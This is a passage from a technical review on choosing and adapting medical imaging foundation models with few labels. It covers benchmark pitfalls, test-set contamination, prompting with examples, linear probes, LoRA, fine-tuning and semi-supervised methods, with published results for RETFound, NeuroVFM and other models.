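RETFound had also loaded incorrectly. The software dropped the weights that encode the position of each image patch, yet logged the load as successful. To guard against both problems with its own data, a hospital can check whether file size, image width or scanner alone predicts the label, and confirm that all the pretrained weights have loaded.

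Alutaibi and Alazmi then repaired RETFound, rebuilt the dataset from a single collection and trained nine models on it. AUROC, averaged over the seven categories, ranged from 0.863 to 0.924, and they did not name a best model. RETFound had the lowest AUROC, but after correction for multiple comparisons it differed reliably from only two of the other eight models. On 721 photographs from a separate collection, it again had the lowest AUROC but the highest accuracy, because its default decisions happened to suit the mix of diseases there. Their main test set of 872 photographs was large enough to reliably detect only accuracy differences of about 2.1 points or more. RETFound's lead in the benchmark by Isztl and colleagues was smaller than that, and a hospital with a hundred test images could not reliably detect it.

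RETFound-Green shows that a good retinal model need not be large or expensive. Engelmann and Bernabeu trained it on 75,000 public photographs for under $100, compared with 904,170 photographs and an estimated $10,000 for RETFound. In classification tests on six datasets, it had 36 statistically significant wins, against 7 for RETFound and 11 for DERETFound, a third retinal model. This count exaggerates the evidence because, for each comparison, they drew 100 random resamples of the same test set and treated them as separate observations, so even a trivial difference could pass as significant. Their finding that a linear probe on RETFound-Green performed about as well as a fully fine-tuned RETFound is more useful to a hospital.

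#### When labels are scarce

None of these benchmarks shows which starting model is best for a hospital with a hundred labels. The smallest dataset that Isztl and colleagues used had 2,264 images, 70% of them for training, and Alutaibi and Alazmi trained each model on 4,024. A network pretrained on photographs can learn what retinal disease looks like from thousands of labelled images. It can learn much less from a hundred, so knowledge from pretraining should matter more.

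In their narrative review, *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, Kishore and Navaneethan (2026) conclude that RETFound's advantage is clearest when labels are scarce and shrinks or disappears when they are plentiful. The review adds no new measurements. RETFound's developers ran experiments with reduced labels, and *MedFMC* tested several models with one to ten patients per class, but neither study repeats the comparison with today's compact networks.

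*Detection of Disease Features on Retinal OCT Scans Using RETFound* (Du, Nair and colleagues, 2024) offers weak support. On 1,770 scans from 110 eyes, RETFound and ResNet-50 performed about equally, with average AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.78 when each finding had its own model, and 0.75 and 0.76 when one model covered all findings. RETFound did better in a comparison using 30 scans from an outside dataset. Du and colleagues call this low-shot learning, but they don't make clear whether they used the 30 scans to train the models or only to test them.

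### A model trained on routine brain scans

Kondepudi and colleagues provide better evidence on labels in *Nature Medicine*. They pretrained their model, NeuroVFM, on 5.24 million CT and MRI volumes (three-dimensional scans) from 566,915 examinations at Michigan Medicine, a university health system. They used all the head and neck scans from over two decades of routine care, without selecting or labelling them for pretraining. The network received a small part of each scan and had to predict the embedding of the hidden part. To do this well, it had to learn what normal and abnormal anatomy look like.

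The test included every patient who had a head or neck scan between June 2023 and May 2024, for a total of more than 21,000 CT and 29,000 MRI examinations. The researchers left each foundation model unchanged and trained the same kind of small classifier on its embeddings for 156 diagnostic tasks. NeuroVFM reached an average AUROC of 0.927 on CT and 0.925 on MRI. It scored 0.022 higher than DINOv3, which was trained on internet images, and 0.029 higher than BiomedCLIP, which was trained on biomedical images and text.

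These leads look small, but they correspond to many labels. Kondepudi and colleagues found that performance rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of positive training examples n:

AUROC ≈ a + b × log₁₀(n)

If two models have the same slope b and one is ahead by Δ, the other needs 10^(Δ/b) times as many positive examples to match it. If each tenfold increase in examples added 0.07 and one model led by 0.022, the other model would need 10^(0.022/0.07), or about 2.1, times as many. In reported measurements, NeuroVFM needed 31.5% to 55.9% fewer positive CT examples than the models compared with it, and 6.5% to 37.9% fewer on MRI. If one of those models needed 100 positive CT examples, NeuroVFM would need between 44 and 69.

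Another hospital may save fewer labels with NeuroVFM, because the model learned from the same health system's scanners and patients that supplied the test, while DINOv3 and BiomedCLIP did not. Still, some outside results are encouraging. Kondepudi and colleagues trained NeuroVFM-based classifiers for Alzheimer's disease on one public research dataset, and these reached AUROCs of 0.935 and 0.881 on two others. HLIP, a model that learned from Michigan scans together with their reports, reached 0.762 and 0.691. However, HLIP did better than NeuroVFM on most tasks in a small public CT collection whose labels closely match what radiologists write in reports. Learning from reports may therefore suit findings that radiologists routinely mention, and learning from images alone may suit diagnoses that they don't.

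Kondepudi and colleagues also compared NeuroVFM with general models on 300 examinations. They connected NeuroVFM to a language model that wrote the findings, and a separate model then sorted each case as unremarkable, routine or urgent. NeuroVFM's findings led to the right category 11.0 percentage points more often than GPT-5's and 20.3 points more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. About 10% of its reports had an error in a key finding, against 20% for GPT-5. Three clinicians preferred its reports to GPT-5's by more than two to one. They didn't know which model had written each report, but all three had co-written the paper.

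This lead over general models did not last. In November 2026, Zhao and colleagues, from the same group, tested newer models on 31,975 questions about brain scans from Michigan and 24 public datasets. Averaged over 17 combinations of task and dataset, GPT-5.4 scored about 7 percentage points higher than NeuroVFM, and Gemma 4 about 6 points higher. NeuroVFM cannot answer questions, so GPT-5.4 answered for it from the findings NeuroVFM had written. This put NeuroVFM at a disadvantage, because GPT-5.4 could not use anything those findings left out.

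The group's new model, Neuro-VL, was trained on over 900,000 examinations and their reports, and scored 15.9 points higher than GPT-5.4 and 16.9 higher than Gemma 4. Part of that lead may come from familiarity with the question format, because GPT-5 models wrote both its training questions and many of the test questions. Many of the reference answers came from the radiologists' reports, and no radiologists took the test, so the scores don't show how any of these models compares with a specialist. Neuro-VL's weights are public, and its language model has 8 billion of them, about 16 gigabytes, so a hospital could test it on its own scans without sending them elsewhere.

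### Test images that the model has already seen

A published score can be too high because the model saw the test images during pretraining, a problem known as contamination. General multimodal models learn from huge collections of web pages, which may include public medical datasets and teaching cases with the diagnosis in the caption. A model that has seen such a case can recall the answer without interpreting the image. If it recalls a share c of the test cases and is right on a share p of the rest, its measured accuracy is:

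c + (1 − c) × p

If a model's true accuracy is 70% and it has memorized the answers to 20% of the test cases, its measured accuracy is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76%. Its accuracy on a hospital's own patients will be six points lower because it hasn't memorized their cases.

Contamination can also affect models that learn without labels. Such a model's embeddings may fit its pretraining images better than new ones, even though it has no diagnoses to recall. Kishore and Navaneethan point out that RETFound's developers used the same groups of patients, from Moorfields Eye Hospital and the UK Biobank research project, for pretraining and some of their tests. This overlap makes the scores on those tests weaker evidence about patients elsewhere, though it doesn't prove that the scores are too high.

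Even when the images are new, scores can be misleading if the wording of the question reveals the answer. AuntMinnie's *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam* reports that OpenAI's o3 model got 67% of the questions right from the text alone and 72% with the images. Most of that score is therefore weak evidence that the model can read images. A hospital can check by repeating its test with the images removed, or with each image swapped for another patient's. If accuracy barely changes, the model is relying mainly on the text.

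The best protection against contamination is to test on unpublished local cases, preferably from after the model's training data ends. Zhao and colleagues did this with their own model by reserving examinations from July 2025 onwards for testing. If a patient had scans from both before and after that date, they kept all of that patient's scans out of training. A hospital that tests a closed model should also have a contract that forbids the provider from training on the hospital's images. Otherwise, the test set could end up in the next version's training data.

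## Ways to adapt a model with few labels

Suppose the hospital's chosen model falls short of the target for effusions. The hospital sets aside 80 of its hundred labelled radiographs for adaptation, 40 with an effusion and 40 without. It could leave the model unchanged and show it some of these images alongside each new one, or it could use them to train anything from a small added classifier to every weight in the model. Methods that change more of the model can correct more of its weaknesses, but they can also fit chance features of those 80 images.

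### Labelled examples in the prompt

A general multimodal model accepts several images in one prompt, so a hospital can give it a few radiographs with their diagnoses and then ask it to diagnose a new one. This method, called in-context learning, does not change the model's weights, so the hospital must send the examples again for each new radiograph. With ten examples per prompt, reading 10,000 radiographs means processing 110,000 images.

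In *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?*, De Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) studied how a model uses labelled images in its prompt. They gave Ministral 3, a small open-weight model, everyday images from three classes with meaningless names, so that it had to rely on the examples. With one example per class, accuracy was 34.4%, about the same as guessing. It rose to 77.2% with two examples per class and 85.4% with five. The model compressed each image into about ten dimensions in which the classes were easy to separate, and used these to compare the new image with the examples. With three examples per class, removing the 15 most important directions cut accuracy by 12.9 percentage points, while removing 128 random directions cut it by 1.9.

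If the model works by comparison, examples that resemble the new image should help most. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Synergizing Discriminative Exemplars and Self-Refined Experience for MLLM-based In-Context Learning*, using Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight general model, on 12 public collections of medical images. Its average accuracy was 41.6% without examples, 40.9% with random examples, and 75.4% when the examples were the training images most similar to each new image. Their full method, which selected examples more carefully and added written rules that the model had derived from 200 training cases, reached 86.3%, compared with 57.1% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash without examples.

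A hospital with 80 labels would probably see smaller gains. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found similar images with a vision model they had already adapted to the task, and they optimized the selection on each collection's full training set. When they used the vision model without adapting it, accuracy was 69.6% with examples and rules, barely above the 67.8% with rules alone. A conventional vision model fine-tuned on the full training sets averaged 86.0%, so most of the improvement probably came from the large number of labels.

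Other studies found that the choice of examples matters. In *In-Context Learning for Wound Classification with Small Multimodal Language Models* (2026), examples similar to the image being classified gave much larger gains than random ones, which helped modestly. *MedICL* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that examples of the wrong image type or style can teach a model the wrong way to answer. Its method, which chooses examples that match the new image's type and anatomy, scored 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended questions than the best unadapted model.

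Examples can also lower accuracy. *MedGPT-oss* (2026) tested six medical models with and without a single example. On one benchmark, the example raised MedGemma's accuracy from 31.0% to 52.2% but made three other models less accurate. On a second benchmark, it lowered the accuracy of five of the six. *SMMILE* (2025), a benchmark designed with clinicians, found that examples substantially improved only a few models. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 one example of typical anatomy and one of atypical anatomy, but the models still did worse on atypical images than on typical ones.

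On 516 public retinal photographs, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model since replaced by newer versions, detected diabetic retinopathy with 84.1% accuracy when given well-chosen examples. A fine-tuned RETFound reached 84.9%. Both 95% confidence intervals extended about four points either way, so the true difference could be several points. Gemini's probabilities were less well calibrated, with an average error of 0.129, compared with 0.081 for RETFound.

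The nearest equivalent with 2026 models is Zhao, Wang and colleagues' test on a retinal collection, although their task was harder because it had more than two categories. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 42.6% without examples, 37.8% with random examples and 57.5% with the full method, while the fine-tuned vision model scored 55.6%. Prompting can therefore match fine-tuning on retinal photographs, but in both comparisons hundreds of labelled images or more were available for prompting.

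### Nearest class average

The hospital can also make the comparison itself, using embeddings. It scales each embedding to length 1, so that only its direction matters, and averages the embeddings in each class:

μ_c = (1/K) × Σ v_i, summed over the K labelled images in class c

To classify a new image with embedding v, the method computes the dot product v · μ_c for each class, where μ_c is the class's average embedding, and chooses the class with the highest result. The dot product multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products. For example, if the average were (0.8, 0.4) for effusion and (0.3, 0.9) for no effusion, a new image with embedding (0.9, 0.4) would score 0.88 for effusion and 0.63 for no effusion. The method would therefore choose effusion.

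This method has nothing to tune and takes a fraction of a second. *PIKACHU* builds a complete adaptation method on it, leaving the medical foundation model unchanged. The method's main weakness is that it represents each class by a single point, the average of its labelled images' embeddings. If small and large effusions look very different, their average may resemble neither. With one image per class, the average is just the embedding of one patient's image. The method also gives every direction in the embedding the same importance, so a difference between scanners can count as much as a difference in disease.

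A more elaborate version uses class averages to correct the predictions that a model makes from text descriptions. *TCLA* (Jiang and Zhou, 2026) takes these averages from several layers of the model and calculates the correction with a formula instead of training it step by step. Across nine datasets, with 50 random draws of the labelled images, balanced accuracy averaged 58.1% for the unadapted model, 65.9% with one image per class and 78.5% with 16. But for detecting COVID-19 on CT, one image per class lowered the score from 80.2% to 79.7%.

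### Linear probe

A linear probe learns which directions in the embedding matter. For two classes, it gives the probability of an effusion as:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · v + b)))

The weights w and the constant b are the values that minimize:

−(1/N) × Σ [y_i ln p_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − p_i)] + λ‖w‖²

The label y_i is 1 for an image with an effusion and 0 for one without. The first term is large when the probe assigns a high probability to the wrong label. The second term, called regularization, penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of this penalty.

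Without the penalty, training would keep increasing the weights once the probe had fitted all 80 images perfectly, pushing every probability towards 0 or 1. A very large λ shrinks all the weights towards zero. If both classes have the same number of images, w then becomes proportional to μ_effusion − μ_no effusion, so the probe ranks images exactly as the nearest class average does. Reducing λ lets the probe give less weight to directions in which images differ for other reasons, such as the scanner.

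The hospital can choose λ by cross-validation. It splits the 80 images into five groups, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until it has tested on every group. It then keeps the λ with the best average result. All images from one patient have to stay in the same group, or the test will be too easy.

A probe also works on the internal layers of an open-weight multimodal model. *MedProb* (2026) tested probes on three of these models, using questions about pathology images. All three probes were more than 71% accurate with 50 labelled examples, and accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points with 1,000. Probes helped most on simple visual questions, where the internal layers sometimes contained the right answer even when the model wrote a wrong one. Prompting worked better for questions that required clinical reasoning.

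### Adding descriptions of the classes

An ordinary probe does not use what a model has learned from text. A model trained on images and their reports can turn a phrase such as "chest radiograph with pleural effusion" into an embedding t_c in the same space as the image embeddings. The unadapted model diagnoses an image by comparing its embedding v with the text embedding t_c for each diagnosis c, and a probe can start from that comparison.

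Shakeri, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models*, gave each class the score:

v · (w_c + α_c t_c)

The probe learns the weights w_c and a multiplier α_c, which sets how much the description counts. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu describe a similar method that adds the penalty λ_c‖w_c − t_c‖² to the training loss. Without labelled images, the best weights equal the description's vector t_c, and labelled images pull the weights away from it. Both methods can fail if the description fits the local task poorly. For example, the model may have learned "effusion" from reports that omit traces of fluid, while the hospital's radiologist labels every trace.

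Shakeri and colleagues tested these ideas on nine tasks, three for each of three models. They used 1 to 16 training images per class and repeated each test with five random draws. The table gives balanced accuracy, averaged over the three tasks for each type of image.

| | Unadapted | Probe, K = 1 | Probe with text, K = 1 | Probe, K = 16 | Probe with text, K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope slides | 48.3% | 52.1% | 55.6% | 80.5% | 81.3% |
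| Retinal photographs | 65.7% | 64.4% | 69.6% | 79.8% | 77.4% |
| Chest radiographs | 60.4% | 46.0% | 58.4% | 60.5% | 64.2% |

Text helped most with one image per class, but with 16 images per class the ordinary probe was ahead on retinal photographs. Chest radiographs were the hardest for the probe. On the CheXpert collection, Shakeri and colleagues found that the probe scored 32.4% with one image per class and 51.7% with 16, while the unadapted model scored 56.1%.

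The chest results may not apply to a new hospital, because Shakeri and colleagues had pretrained the chest model on other images from two of the three collections they tested it on. They also used as many labelled images for tuning as for training, so a 16-image result could require 32 labelled images per class.

Prompt learning, a related approach, replaces words in the description with lists of numbers that training adjusts. It did poorly on chest radiographs, where CoOp, the best-known version, scored 37.6% with one image per class. It can also take much more computing power, because training has to pass through the whole text encoder. Shakeri and colleagues measured up to 28 gigabytes of graphics memory for one version, compared with about 0.8 for the probe with text.

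### LoRA

The methods above leave the image encoder unchanged, so they cannot recover a detail that its embeddings have lost. If the encoder ignores a thin line of fluid at the edge of the lung, no classifier trained on its output can find it. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, changes the encoder by adding a correction to some of its weight matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, a rank-4 correction uses a 1,024 × 4 matrix B and a 4 × 1,024 matrix A. The hospital trains only A and B. One of them usually starts at zero, so the adapted model starts out identical to the original. A rank-4 correction can change the output in only four independent directions, and a higher rank allows more.

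LoRA usually requires a graphics card. The hospital also has to choose the rank, which matrices to correct, the size of each training step and when to stop. With 80 images, it has few to spare for testing these choices. *LLM is Not All You Need* (2026) applied rank-4 LoRA to the four-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3, training for one pass through the images.

Published gains from LoRA sometimes combine the effect of adaptation with the effect of using a different model. *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (Prottasha and Rafi, 2025) reports 80.4% accuracy for MedGemma with LoRA and 69.6% for GPT-4 without adaptation. A hospital deciding whether to use LoRA needs a comparison of MedGemma with and without it.

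### Full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. The hospital places a new classifier on the model, measures its error on a small batch of labelled images, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

θ ← θ − η × ∇L(θ)

Here θ is all the weights, L is the error and η is the step size. Repeating this step many times can teach the encoder new visual features, but the encoder can also learn to recognize individual training images by their noise, text markers or scanner.

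#### Counting what each method learns

The table compares the methods for a two-class task and an embedding of 1,024 numbers. LoRA and full fine-tuning usually also train a classifier, which adds about 1,025 values.

| Method | What training adjusts | Values learned |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | Nothing | 0 |
| Nearest class average | Nothing, although it stores two averages | 0 |
| Linear probe | 1,024 weights and one constant | 1,025 |
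| LoRA, rank 4 | A correction to one 1,024 × 1,024 matrix | 8,192 |
| Full fine-tuning | The same matrix | 1,048,576 |

RETFound has 24 layers, each with the equivalent of four matrices of this size in its attention mechanism, which combines information from different parts of the image. A rank-4 correction to all 96 matrices would have 786,432 values to learn, while full fine-tuning would adjust all 303 million values in the model.

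A model with more adjustable values overfits more easily, learning patterns that hold only in its training images. For example, it may link effusion to a marker that happens to appear on most of the 40 radiographs with an effusion. Eighty labels give little evidence against such patterns, and a model with millions of adjustable values can fit many of them.

A linear probe often works with 80 labels, even though it has to learn 1,025 values, because the pretrained model already represents images so that a few directions separate the classes, and regularization keeps the weights on the other directions small. LoRA and full fine-tuning also benefit from pretraining, because they start from weights that already work and finish near them if training is short and the steps are small.

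The design of a method can matter more than the number of parameters it trains. *Dual-Kernel Adapter* (2026) compares a linear probe with adapters (small trainable layers added to a model) on breast ultrasound. With one, four and eight images per class, the probe's accuracy was 66.3%, 74.2% and 78.4%. A standard adapter scored almost the same (65.9%, 74.1% and 79.3%), but an adapter with a different design reached 71.2%, 79.8% and 82.3%.

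The best method also depends on the number of labels. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which a probe could beat full fine-tuning with very few examples. With more than about 30 examples per class, full fine-tuning did better on all 11 datasets. The hospital has slightly more than that, at 40 per class, but 30 is not a safe threshold for medical images, and the experiments tested the models only on data similar to their training data.

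#### Feature distortion

Fine-tuning can make a model better on images like those it was tuned on and worse on images from elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to "feature distortion", in which fine-tuning changes how the model represents the first kind of image but leaves its representation of other images largely as it was. The classifier then fits the changed features and works less well on the unchanged ones.

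Suppose, for example, that the correct score for an image is x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two measurements of the image. Pretraining has already produced the feature x₁ + x₂, and the classifier only has to learn a multiplier v, which starts at 0 and should end at 1. On the hospital's own scanner, x₂ is always 0.

A probe leaves the feature alone and learns v = 1, which is correct for any scanner. Fine-tuning raises v and the feature's weight on x₁ together until their product is 1. With small training steps, this happens when v is about 0.79 and the weight on x₁ about 1.27. The weight on x₂ stays at 1, because x₂ is 0 in every training image. The fine-tuned score is therefore:

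0.79 × (1.27x₁ + x₂) ≈ x₁ + 0.79x₂

This is correct on the hospital's scanner, but on a scanner where x₂ varies, the model gives that measurement only 79% of the weight it should have.

The remedy is to train a probe first and start fine-tuning from its solution. In the example, v would start at 1 and the training error would already be zero, so fine-tuning would change nothing. In practice the probe leaves some error, and fine-tuning can reduce it with much smaller changes to the features.

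Kumar and colleagues proved a more general version of the argument for networks with two linear layers. They then tested it with real networks on ten distribution shifts, including one from photographs to drawings and one between satellite images of different continents.

| | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Probe, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

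Stopping training early did not solve the problem. Fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, against 67.1% for the probe, even when the stopping point and step size were chosen using the shifted test data.

The argument for a probe over fine-tuning depends on good pretrained features and a large shift between the training data and the new data. When the two were closely alike, fine-tuning was more accurate on both. On a fresh set of small everyday photographs, for example, fine-tuning scored 92.3% and the probe 82.7%. None of the ten shifts involved medical images, and the training sets had at least 20,000 examples. The results are therefore a reason for a hospital to try a probe first, but they don't show how much accuracy it would lose by fine-tuning on 80 radiographs.

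A probe can also lose accuracy when the data change. *A Foundation Language-Image Model of the Retina (FLAIR)* (2023) reports that linear probes appeared to perform less well on new data sources than the unadapted model using text descriptions. The descriptions don't depend on the hospital's images, so they can't reflect the peculiarities of its scanner.

### Using local images without labels

A model can learn what the hospital's images usually look like from the unlabelled radiographs in the archive, but without labels it cannot learn directly which of them show an effusion.

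The simplest method recomputes a network's normalization statistics from the hospital's own images. Some networks, including ResNet-50, rescale the values inside each layer as (x − m)/s, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation from earlier training. Suppose m is 100 and s is 20, but the hospital's scanner raises every value by 20. A value that should be 110 becomes 130, and the network rescales it to 1.5 instead of 0.5. Recomputing m from the hospital's images gives 120, which restores the rescaled value to 0.5.

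This can go wrong if the patients differ as well as the scanner. If most of the local images come from a ward where effusions are common, the new mean includes the effect of the disease, and subtracting that mean removes part of the signal. The method also does nothing for most transformer networks, such as RETFound, because they compute these statistics separately for each image.

Entropy minimization goes further by training the model to be more certain about unlabelled images. For each image, it reduces:

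H(p) = −Σ p_c ln p_c

Entropy minimization adapts a model without labels by training it to make more certain predictions on the hospital's images. With two classes, the entropy is 0.69 when the model gives each a probability of 0.5, and 0.33 when it gives one of them 0.9. Training usually adjusts only a small set of weights, such as those that rescale values after normalization. The method assumes that a good boundary between classes does not run through a dense group of similar images. However, low entropy does not guarantee accuracy, since a model that calls every radiograph clear with a probability of 1 has an entropy of zero. Methods that use no labels often make models worse, so the hospital should compare the adapted model with the original on labelled images.

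Semi-supervised learning is safer because some labels remain to guide it. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu begin with text descriptions of the classes and use them to give each unlabelled image a provisional label, which can be split between classes. They then recompute the weights for each class:

w_c = t_c + a × Σ v_i (labelled images in class c) + b × Σ z_ic v_i (unlabelled images)

Here z_ic is the share of unlabelled image i that belongs to class c, and a and b set the influence of each group. The new weights give better provisional labels, and the method repeats the two steps three times. It takes about 25 milliseconds on a laptop, even for a large dataset.

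The method was tested on 12 datasets with three medical models and 50 random draws of the labelled images. Average balanced accuracy rose from 57.8% with one labelled image per class to 65.4% with 16. With one labelled image per class, the method did about as well as the best comparable method did with four. Adding just eight unlabelled images per class gave a noticeable improvement, so the method doesn't need a large archive of unlabelled images.

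Part of the gain came from requiring the provisional labels to have the same class proportions as the labelled set. With one labelled image per class, this requirement added about 5.1 points. In the example hospital, however, it would wrongly mark a large share of the archive as positive, because half of the 80 labelled images show an effusion but only 5% of the archive might. The hospital would have to enter the archive's estimated proportions instead.

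### Comparing the methods

The best recent results with few labels come from methods that combine several of these ideas. *BiomedAP* adapts the biomedical model BiomedCLIP by learning extra inputs for both its image and text encoders. Training keeps the learned descriptions close to expert-written text and to the average embedding of each class. *Prompt-Anchored Residual Adaptation for Biomedical Vision-Language Models* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) adapts the same model with a method called PARA. PARA uses LoRA and class averages to make a second prediction, then mixes it with the unadapted model's prediction. The second prediction gets more weight when the labelled images agree with one another and differ from the text.

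Each study used 11 datasets and reported average accuracy for different numbers of labelled images per class:

| Study | Method | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedAP | Unadapted, with better descriptions | 56.0% | 56.0% | 56.0% |
| BiomedAP | Linear probe | 51.8% | 60.5% | 68.8% |
| BiomedAP | BiomedAP | 63.6% | 67.9% | 75.1% |
| Kang and colleagues | Unadapted | 54.4% | 54.4% | 54.4% |
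| Kang and colleagues | LoRA with text descriptions | 54.8% | 55.2% | 59.7% |
| Kang and colleagues | Probe with text | 54.0% | 62.4% | 70.6% |
| Kang and colleagues | PARA | 58.7% | 66.1% | 76.0% |

BiomedAP's accuracy rose from 63.57% with one image per class to 75.09% with 16, while its lead over the linear probe fell from 11.8 points to 6.3. Much of this lead came from the two extra components, which link the encoders and keep the descriptions in place. Without them, the method scored 55.2% with one image and 69.7% with 16.

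LoRA's results depended heavily on the rest of the method. When combined with just text descriptions, it gained only about five points between one and 16 images per class, and the simpler probe with text did much better. PARA, which includes LoRA, had the highest accuracy in Kang and colleagues' comparison. So a hospital that sees little improvement from LoRA can't conclude that changing the encoder is useless.

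These averages don't show how much accuracy depends on which images the radiologist labels. BiomedAP's results come from three random draws of images, whereas Kang and colleagues used the same 20 draws for every method. On a COVID-19 task, CoOp's accuracy ranged from 33.9% to 74.4% depending on the draw. Averaged over its worst fifth of draws, each of the 13 adaptation methods they tested did worse than the unadapted model when given one image per class, but better when given 16.

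A hospital with only one set of labelled images can still roughly estimate this variation. It can train a probe with text on several random halves of its 80 images and score each version on the images left out. Training takes seconds once the embeddings exist. If accuracy varies greatly between halves, 40 images are too few for a dependable result, and more labels will probably help more than a more complicated method.

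## How many labelled images have been enough

In the best-known result, a classifier trained on 45 radiographs was non-inferior to radiologists at detecting tuberculosis. The example hospital has 80 labelled radiographs for adaptation, more than that classifier was trained on. But most other low counts come from studies that compared a model with other models rather than with specialists, and on some tasks hundreds of labelled images have still given poor accuracy.

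### Tuberculosis with 45 radiographs

Chen and colleagues adapted their chest radiograph model to ten tasks using 684,955 radiographs from India, the United States and China. They varied the number of training images and compared three methods: a linear probe, a small nonlinear classifier trained on the same embeddings, and fine-tuning the whole network. Unlike a linear probe, a nonlinear classifier can learn how features interact, for example that one matters only when another is present.

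With 45 radiographs, the nonlinear classifier reached an AUROC of 0.95 for tuberculosis. Those 45 included both classes, so the smaller class had at most 22 images. This was a strong test because the patients came from outside the training data and microbiology determined who had the disease.

The abstract leaves out the number of radiologists, the non-inferiority margin and how much the result varied between sets of 45 radiographs. All three affect how far a hospital can rely on the claim. Kang and colleagues' repeated draws showed that a lucky set of images can make a small number look sufficient.

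The count of 45 also excludes the labels on the more than 800,000 radiographs used to pretrain the model. Pretraining had already taught it to separate many normal radiographs from abnormal ones, which probably helps a lot in finding tuberculosis if most people without the disease have clear lungs. Telling tuberculosis from old scars or other infections is harder, and 45 labels may not be enough for it.

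Kazemzadeh, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning Detection of Active Pulmonary Tuberculosis at Chest Radiography*, built a system that matched radiologists, but they used far more labelled images. They trained and tested it on 165,754 images from 22,284 people in ten countries, according to Physician's Weekly (2022). One of their test sets had 1,236 people, about 210 of them with active tuberculosis.

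Chen and colleagues' approach did much worse at predicting severe outcomes of COVID-19. The AUROC was only 0.75 with 528 radiographs, nearly twelve times as many. If the scores in the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, then at 95% specificity an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a sensitivity of about 75%, and an AUROC of 0.75 to about 24%.

On both tasks, Uddin and Sellergren report, the nonlinear classifier outperformed a fine-tuned network, as the risk of overfitting with few labels would suggest.

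### Matching a model trained on all the labels

Most claims about saving labels compare an adapted model with one trained on a full dataset and give the saving as a percentage. To plan its labelling, a hospital has to convert that percentage into a number of images.

The range is especially wide for REMEDIS, Azizi and colleagues' training method. The journal version of their study, *Robust and data-efficient generalization of self-supervised machine learning for diagnostic imaging* (2023), covers 15 test datasets and six kinds of imaging. REMEDIS needed 1% to 33% of the retraining data in new settings, which would be 100 to 3,300 images at a site with 10,000 labelled ones. The example hospital's 80 labels would be 1% of a set of 8,000 images, or 33% of a set of about 240.

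These are illustrations, because neither the abstract nor Azizi and colleagues' explanation of the work gives the sizes of the full sets. In that explanation, Azizi and colleagues also describe a second target, which is performance equivalent to that of clinical experts or good enough to be clinically useful. But the 1% to 33% range comes from the comparison with other models.

#### RETFound

In *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images*, Zhou, Chia and colleagues (2023) trained one version of RETFound on retinal photographs and another on 736,442 OCT scans. They hid 75% of each photograph, or 85% of each scan, and the network learned to reconstruct the missing parts. They then fine-tuned RETFound for each task and compared it with three networks of the same design but different pretraining, two on everyday photographs and one on retinal images alone.

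RETFound graded diabetic retinopathy about as well as the other networks with 45% of the training labels from MESSIDOR-2, a French collection of 1,748 photographs, and 50% of those from IDRiD, an Indian collection of 516. If 55% of each collection went into training, as in the study's hospital data, those shares come to about 430 and 140 photographs. Another 15% of each collection, about 260 and 80 photographs, would have been used to choose which version of the model to keep, and these need labels too.

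For predicting heart failure or a heart attack within three years, RETFound outperformed the other networks with only 10% of the labels. The main paper doesn't give the number of images this represents. The performance it had to beat was also low, since even with all the labels, RETFound's AUROC was only 0.794 for heart failure and 0.737 for heart attack.

The confidence intervals make RETFound's lead look more certain than it is. Zhou and colleagues trained each model five times, with the training images in a different order each time, and calculated the intervals from those five results. An interval such as 0.941 to 0.944 therefore leaves out the uncertainty from which patients happened to be in the test set, which is usually larger.

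Labelled images from one country did not replace labelled images from another. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RETFound on APTOS-2019, a collection from India, the model's AUROC was 0.943 on other photographs from that collection but only 0.738 on MESSIDOR-2. Fine-tuning on MESSIDOR-2 itself raised the MESSIDOR-2 figure to 0.884. Differences in grading may explain part of the gap, since a panel of three retina specialists graded MESSIDOR-2, while a single clinician may have graded APTOS-2019.

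The model fine-tuned on APTOS-2019 scored 0.822 on IDRiD, another dataset from India. The paper gives the same figure and interval for a model fine-tuned on IDRiD itself, so one of the two results may be a copying error.

Predictions of stroke also became less accurate when Zhou and colleagues tested on participants in UK Biobank instead of patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital. The AUROC fell by 0.16 with photographs and 0.19 with OCT.

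#### TANGERINE

The same percentage of training labels can mean very different amounts of labelling work, even within one study. In *A computationally frugal, open-source chest CT foundation model for thoracic disease detection* (2026), McConnell, Vasudev and colleagues pretrained a model called TANGERINE on 98,588 chest CT scans, using the same hide-and-reconstruct method as RETFound. They then fine-tuned it for several tasks with 100%, 40% and 10% of the training labels. The counts below are calculated from each dataset's size and the approximate share used for training.

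| Task | Full training set | 10% of it | Result with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstitial lung abnormalities, UK | 460 scans | 46 scans | Better than every comparison model trained on all 460 |
| Calcium in the heart's arteries, US | About 105 scans | About 11 scans | No significant difference from Google's CT model |
| 17 findings, US | About 1,800 scans | About 180 scans | No significant difference from Google's CT model |
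| 18 findings, Turkey | About 39,400 scans | About 3,900 scans | Comparable to Google's CT model trained on all the labels |

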